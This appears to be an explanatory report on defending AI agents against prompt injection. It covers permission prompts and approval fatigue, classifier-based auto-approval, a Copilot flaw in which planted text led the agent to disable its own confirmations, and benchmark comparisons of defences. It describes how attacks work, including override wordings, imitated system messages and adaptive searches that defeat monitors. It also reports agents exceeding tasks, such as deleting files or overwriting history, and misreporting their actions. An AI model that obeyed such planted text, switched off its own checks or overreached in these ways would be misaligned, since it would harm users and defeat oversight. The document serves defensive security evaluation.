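A classifier that scans incoming text detected none of the 108 data attacks. A model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request allowed 94 and referred the other 14 to a person. For 13 of those, it gave a reason unrelated to the attack, so the person would probably have looked for the wrong problem.

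The attacker has to know how the agent formats its data, and the researchers could discover this format for every product they attacked. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the technique outside research. Choi told the publication that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had confirmed the attack, but that his team had not heard of any fix.

### Approval fatigue

Even a good permission prompt does little if the user has stopped reading prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the calls are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex also approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

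An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, a research company replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have felt they had little to lose. Anthropic, which commissioned the study, also has an interest in showing that its automatic alternative works better.

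People without a software background also approve actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and every prompt described the action in plain language. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. The assistant overreached without an attacker's involvement, and some approvals may have been sensible. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

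Reducing the number of prompts didn't solve this. Another group in Yan's study first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. That percentage isn't fully comparable with the other group's, since participants who had written a "never" rule didn't see the actions it blocked.

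Some users turn the approval prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Other users save approvals that are far too broad, such as one for every command that begins with "python". Planted text can also make the agent delay a call until a later user message, and a saved approval can cover that call.

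### Letting a classifier decide

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier replaces the user for most approvals. It became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a call gets through:

1. Reads, searches and calls covered by the user's narrow allow rules run immediately. Auto mode sets aside broad rules that would permit arbitrary code.
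2. File edits inside the project also run, since the user can review them later through version control.
3. Other calls go to a fast filter, which answers only whether to block.
4. If the filter flags a call, the classifier considers it again with written reasoning and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Planted text therefore can't reach it directly, and a misled agent can't use its explanations to justify a call. However, the classifier also can't check where a tool call's arguments came from. In the attack with the false maintainer, it would receive the user's request for the maintainer's fix and the command to install a package, but not the comment that connected them. It might still block the command for another reason.

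OpenAI took a different approach with Codex, where most actions run inside a sandbox and a separate agent reviews those that need to go beyond it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. The context could help it judge the request, but might also expose it to the false data that misled the main agent.

Both companies report how often their systems miss calls they should block. The tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the products.

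| System | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases in which the agent overreached | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic injections for running code or stealing data | 0.7% |

The 17% is about nine cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the call as approved by the user. For instance, asking an agent to clean up a pull request doesn't authorize it to overwrite the pull request's history. On 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees, the system wrongly blocked 0.4%. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, but it missed fewer dangerous calls.

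Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 injection scenarios, each tried ten times. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average attack success rate for its latest models was only 0.09% without permission checks, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier helped. Codex's automatic review had a clearer benefit for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

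*Ajar* (2026), an independent comparison of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when they put the instruction in the user's input. Treating that instruction as the user's consent is reasonable if the user wrote it, but people also paste in text from emails and web pages. Anthropic says it designed the classifier never to approve certain calls, including those that send secrets to outside services, whatever the user's message says.

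After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that automatic review does not guarantee security, since their testers sometimes misled it.

### Keeping approval settings out of the agent's reach

None of these checks helps if the agent can turn them off. Johann Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* that GitHub Copilot's agent in VS Code could do this in 2025. The agent could write files in the user's project without approval, including one that could hold a setting to disable all confirmations. A planted instruction could lead the agent to change that setting and then run commands on the user's computer.

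The user could review the edit only after the agent had saved it. GitHub explains that clicking "keep" did nothing, because the change was already on disk and VS Code had begun to use it. Approval has to come before the side effect, and here editing a text file was enough to cause one.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that August. MITRE's public catalogue entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-53773*, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as "total".

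According to GitHub, VS Code's agent can no longer edit files outside the project, and the user must now confirm before it edits sensitive files such as configuration files. The first change alone wouldn't have stopped Rehberger's attack, because his settings file was inside the project. Microsoft warns that the confirmation requirement doesn't guarantee protection against changes made through commands or other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass it.

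A harness can avoid part of the problem by ignoring permissive settings in a project. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't turn on auto mode or the mode that bypasses permission checks. If the file requests the bypass mode, the session starts with manual approval. This restriction also protects a user who downloads a project whose author set the file to request either mode.

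The settings that do count need to be stored where none of the agent's tools, including its command line, can change them. A builder can keep them under an administrator's account, or outside the folders that the sandbox lets the agent change. Other agents' settings need the same protection, because an agent that can't change its own approval rules might still be able to change another's. Rehberger points out that developers often keep several agents' configuration files in one project.

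## Testing whether the separation holds

A builder who has combined several of these defences still has to find out whether outside text can make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. The practical way is to attack a test copy of the agent:

1. Write ordinary user tasks and a list of side effects that the agent must never cause.
2. Put test text only in places where an outsider could write.
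3. Run the user tasks without any attack, with the defence on and off.
4. Run them again with the attacks, and judge each run by what changed in the test accounts.
5. Explain the defence to testers and let them revise their attacks until they succeed or run out of time.

Most published evaluations skip the last step, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

### Tasks and forbidden side effects

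For the agent that sends the quarterly report to Alice, part of the test might look like this.

| User task | Where the outsider writes | Forbidden side effect | Where the checker looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the quarterly report to Alice | A comment in the report | An email to anyone except Alice | Sent mail |
| Send the quarterly report to Alice | The name of another file on the shared drive | Alice receives a different file | Attachments in sent mail |
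| Summarize this morning's emails | An incoming email | Someone outside the company can open a file | File permissions |
| Send the report to everyone on the list in the planning document | A comment below the list | An email to an address that appears only in the comment | Sent mail |

The attack in the first row needs only tools that the user's task also needs, so a defence can't pass by switching tools off. In the last row, the user has allowed the agent to take the report's recipient from a document, so a defence that ignores all outside text fails the task.

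The test also needs harmless tasks that use the same tools as the attacks, or a defence that blocked every email would look perfect. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training a small model that checks tool calls before they run. It pairs dangerous examples with harmless tasks that use the same tools, so that the model can't learn to judge a call by the tool's name.

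### Where the test text goes

AgentDojo places one of its attacks in the main text of a website owned by Dora, an ordinary user in the simulation. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentDyn* that Dora wouldn't plant an attack on her own site, so a defence can't tell whether the text expresses her wishes. In their benchmark, on a web page, an attacker can write only in the advertising banner, because outsiders can buy that space. They also kept web pages as HTML and used GitHub's real notification address, because an agent can reasonably use such clues to judge a source.

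The objection is fair in Dora's case. But some attackers build entire websites, as with the fake Python library, so a test should also include pages that the attacker controls completely and report the results for them separately.

### Judging by what changed

An agent's final message is poor evidence of what it did. The agent may report sending an email when the mail tool failed to send it or, like TrendAI's ticket-sorting agent, mention only the harmless part of its work. The checker should therefore compare the test accounts before and after each run.

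Asking a language model to judge is easier but less reliable. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, had GPT-5-mini predict from an agent's first response whether an attack would succeed, then compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's fixed checks. The judge missed no successful attacks, but it counted many failed attacks as successes. When the agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only 52.3% of the attacks it counted as successes had succeeded, and with GPT-5 the figure was 29.4%. The researchers had told the judge to reward partial progress, which probably explains some of the errors.

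The runs without attacks show how much the defence reduces the agent's usefulness to the user. Agents behave differently from run to run, so it helps to repeat these runs and average the results. Runs that end in an error should stay in the total, because a defence that makes the agent crash also makes it less useful.

### Ten defences against the same attacks

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* compares SARA with nine other defences on the same tasks. The table gives the AgentDojo results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The counts are the published rates multiplied by the number of attack attempts, 3,528.

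| Defence | What it does | Successful attacks | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 557 | 15.79% | 72.46% |
| AIRGuard | Checks authority and trust before each call | 470 | 13.32% | 65.58% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 469 | 13.29% | 73.19% |
| ClawGuard | Enforces rules drawn from the user's goal | 160 | 4.54% | 68.84% |
| PI Detector | Filters outside text | 139 | 3.94% | 44.20% |
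| Tool filter | Disables tools the task doesn't seem to need | 71 | 2.01% | 66.67% |
| IPIGuard | Plans the order of tool calls in advance | 49 | 1.39% | 69.93% |
| MELON | Repeats the step without the user's request | 30 | 0.85% | 63.77% |
| AttriGuard | Repeats the step with weakened outside text | 17 | 0.48% | 59.06% |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading and tracks data | 4 | 0.11% | 40.94% |
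| SARA | Checks each call against the request and earlier results | 2 | 0.06% | 66.67% |

SARA let through two fewer attacks than CaMeL out of 3,528, which is too small a difference to rank them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the agent, CaMeL did better, with about 10 successful attacks against it and 22 against SARA. The evidence that spotlighting improves benign utility is just as weak. In 92 tasks run three times each, the agent completed 202 of 276 runs with spotlighting and 200 without it.

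The difference in utility between CaMeL and SARA is much larger. With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by nearly 32 percentage points and SARA by about 6. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the losses were about 16 and 7 points. CaMeL's loss depends heavily on the model, perhaps because the model must first write a correct program. The tool filter's loss varied even more, from 6 points with GPT-4o-mini to 48 with Gemini, so a builder can't assume that a published utility figure will hold for another model.

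The paper's figures for utility under attack also need careful reading, because they include every run in which the user's task succeeded, apparently even if the attacker's did too. AgentDojo's own measure excludes runs with the attacker's side effects. Under the paper's definition, a report sent to both Alice and the stranger would count as a success for the user.

This comparison is weaker evidence for SARA than the count of two successful attacks against it suggests. SARA's designers ran the comparison themselves, and both models in the main comparison were small and are now old. The attacks used four fixed wordings, which either told the model to ignore earlier instructions, imitated a system message, stressed the request's importance, or posed as guidance about tools. Every defence faced the same four, and the paper reports no attacks revised to get past SARA.

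### When a weak model looks safe

The same paper contains an example of a misleadingly low attack success rate. Without any defence, 4.02% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, compared with 14.71% on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. A reader who saw only these figures might choose the smaller model for its security.

But the smaller model completed only 34.42% of ordinary tasks, while the larger one completed 55.07%. The smaller model's tool calls also failed more often, at rates of 19–35% compared with 11–17%. Many of its runs broke down before the attack could have any effect. Hofer and colleagues suspected the same of Gemma 3 4B, which resisted their attacks better than Qwen3-4B but was also worse at ordinary tasks.

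AgentDojo includes a control that gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, which shows whether the agent can achieve it at all. If it can't, a failed attack with the same goal isn't evidence of resistance.

### Tasks that need a stranger's instructions

A defence can also look good because the user tasks are too predictable. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. In most of the others, such as paying a bill from a named file, the agent can predict the sequence of calls from the request, so holding it to its first plan does little to reduce the number of tasks it completes.

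The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals, which combine into 560 attack cases. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.49 in AgentDojo. The agent can't finish any task without following at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page may include an instruction to log in first, and the login may require a code sent by email. The table shows results for several defences, all tested with GPT-4o except Meta-SecAlign, which is a separately trained Llama model.

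| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% |
| Spotlighting | 55.00% | 52.24% | 27.61% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 60.00% | 20.80% | 27.15% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.85% |
| Tool filter | 8.33% | 4.91% | 4.22% |
| DRIFT (plan with approved changes) | 30.00% | 27.09% | 0.83% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
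| Meta-SecAlign | 55.00% | 53.35% | 8.98% |

CaMeL stopped every attack and completed no tasks. It builds its program from the user's request alone, so it could not include a step that the agent would only find later on a web page. The tool filter had a similar problem because it disabled tools that seemed irrelevant at the start. ProtectAI's classifier misclassified the helpful instructions as attacks. PromptGuard 2 let most of them through, but when it detected an attack, it discarded the entire tool result, including information the agent needed.

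Li and colleagues designed these tasks to require changes of plan, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't mean that it is useless for ordinary office work. The result also may not hold for every version of the benchmark. In the SARA paper, which uses 141 tasks under the AgentDyn name, CaMeL completed 25.30% with GPT-4o-mini and 49.41% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

AgentDyn also leaves out the user. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. That made the runs comparable but removed a defence that many products rely on. A builder whose harness asks for approval could test it with a simulated user who knows the task and answers its requests.

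The benchmark is a better test of usefulness than of security. Its main results use a single well-known attack wording, and they use older models because Li and colleagues thought newer ones had probably been trained on that wording. They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models.

### Letting testers adapt

Fixed attacks test a defence against text written without that defence in mind, but a real attacker can study the defence first. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

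Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes several texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and bases the next texts on the best ones. In the version they used on AgentDojo, a language model suggests how to change the texts. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

Fixed attacks on AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, and as little as 1% against repeating the user's request after each tool result. The automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. It raised attack success against Meta-SecAlign from 2% to 96%. It also got past filters from Protect AI, Meta and Google more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth filter, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

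Attackers can exploit the design of MELON, which uses a comparison run that replaces the user's request with one for a summary. A search for attack texts designed without knowledge of this run still succeeded in 76% of cases, because it happened to find texts that worked only alongside the user's real request. A search designed with full knowledge of MELON soon found a text that told the model to ignore the attacker's orders if it was only summarizing a file. The comparison run then made no suspicious call, and attack success rose to 95%.

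The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios and defences, while the competition's participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence try to break it by hand, since its designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

These rates come from tests with a patient attacker who had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, could also see the classifier's confidence score. An attacker who emails a company's assistant gets much less feedback, so the rates don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. The tests do show that a defence can score well on fixed attacks and still fail against a determined attacker.

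The 12 defences also don't include CaMeL or any other system that keeps outside text away from the planning model. Five of the paper's 14 authors had worked on CaMeL, so an independent team would be better placed to attack it. More persuasive wording in the retrieved text can't add a tool call to a CaMeL program, so testers would have to look for what the rules leave open, such as which file the agent sends to Alice or whether a tool description can influence the plan.

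#### How good the testers need to be

A defence can look strong because the attacks used to test it are weak. Hofer and colleagues had language models write reusable attack texts intended to work across many tasks, then tried them on an agent running GPT-5. The attacks succeeded in 0.4% of attempts when GPT-5-mini wrote them and 4.7% when GPT-5 did. A builder who tested only with attacks from the smaller model would have underestimated the risk about twelvefold.

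Testers also need to attack the model that the agent will use. Hofer and colleagues took texts that a gradient-based search had optimized against Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The texts kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models but succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Models also differ in which styles of attack work on them. Texts that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first try but usually failed on GPT-5. The attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 built on the user's task instead of trying to override it. A test set of crude commands would therefore miss the attacks most likely to work on a stronger model.

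This kind of testing is practical, since a language model's search took about 0.6 hours on average for each combination of user task and attacker's goal.

### Low rates and repeated attempts

An attack success rate usually describes a single attempt, but an attacker can send a hundred emails. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for the same chance, which may still take very little effort if the attacker can automate them.

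The average success rate can also hide how many tasks are at risk. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on GPT-5, reusable texts succeeded in 4.7% of attempts and texts tailored to a single task in 4.5%. The tests made four separate attempts at each of 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. The reusable texts succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations, while the tailored ones did so on only about 14% but worked more reliably on those. A test report should therefore give both the success rate per attempt and the share of tasks on which any attempt succeeded.

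A percentage reduction can also hide the risk that remains. Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard reduced average attack success on AgentDojo and AgentDyn by 77.3%, while utility fell by 2.8 points. A reduction of that size would lower a 20% success rate to about 4.5%, and an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeating an attack doesn't help against a fixed rule that covers it, such as a list of approved recipients. Testers should try each way around such a rule once, but they should run the same attack many times against a defence that relies on a model's judgement.

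### A test on live accounts

Simulated mailboxes leave out some of the ways real software handles messages. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested the OpenClaw agent on a server with working email, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram accounts, a browser and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They gave it an invented user's files, which they restored before each run.

The attacker had five goals, including emailing out a summary of the inbox, turning off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked sent mail, transaction records and the firewall's status for side effects. The table shows attack success by channel for 169 cases per model. A gist is a page of text that anyone can publish on GitHub.

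| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gist | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

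Zhao and colleagues identify two recurring failures, one of which is that the agent trusted strangers in group chats. By default, anyone in a group could address OpenClaw, and its harness gave their messages the same role tag as the owner's, while tool results had their own tag. As with the issue titles in Cline's prompt, even a model that respected role tags perfectly could not have told who was speaking, so the remedy is to change the harness.

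This fault accounts for most of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures, 15 of which came from group chats. In the other channels, attacks succeeded in 3 of 154 cases, or about 2%. The overall rate therefore depends on how many cases the designers wrote for each channel, so builders will learn more from the results for the channels their own agents use.

In the other failure, the agent carried out planted instructions mixed in with the steps of a legitimate task. In the local document cases, the user asked the agent to complete the items on a to-do list in order, and the attacker had added text to the list. These actions may not all count as unauthorized, since the user had told the agent to follow the list. SARA's designers exclude requests that hand over complete control in this way. Still, few people who ask for help with a team's to-do list would expect the agent to turn off their firewall.

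In the repository attacks, the malicious code ran when the agent loaded a package, as in the Cline case, so the model could only decide whether to use the package. The attacks didn't depend on persuading the model with text. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are a reason to test what installed code can reach.

#### The two-layer defence

Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of protection. The first searches incoming text for suspicious patterns before the model reads it. The second applies fixed rules to each proposed tool call, based on the call's arguments and the first layer's warnings, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The researchers wrote seven extra rules for sensitive resources such as the wallet.

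With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent, no attack in the 169 cases reached its goal. On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence held 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked 1. That suggests few interruptions, but the researchers don't report how many of the tasks the agent completed with the defence on. They also expect more interruptions in settings that need more rules.

The perfect score counts dangerous calls that the defence sent to a person as successes, which is valid only if the person would refuse them. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did not refuse a clearly dangerous command. A test of the whole system would have to include people who see the approval prompt after a long series of harmless ones.

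The defence was also tailored to the attacks in LivePI, and the researchers tested it with only one model and do not claim that it protects against other attacks. Even if the 169 cases were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.
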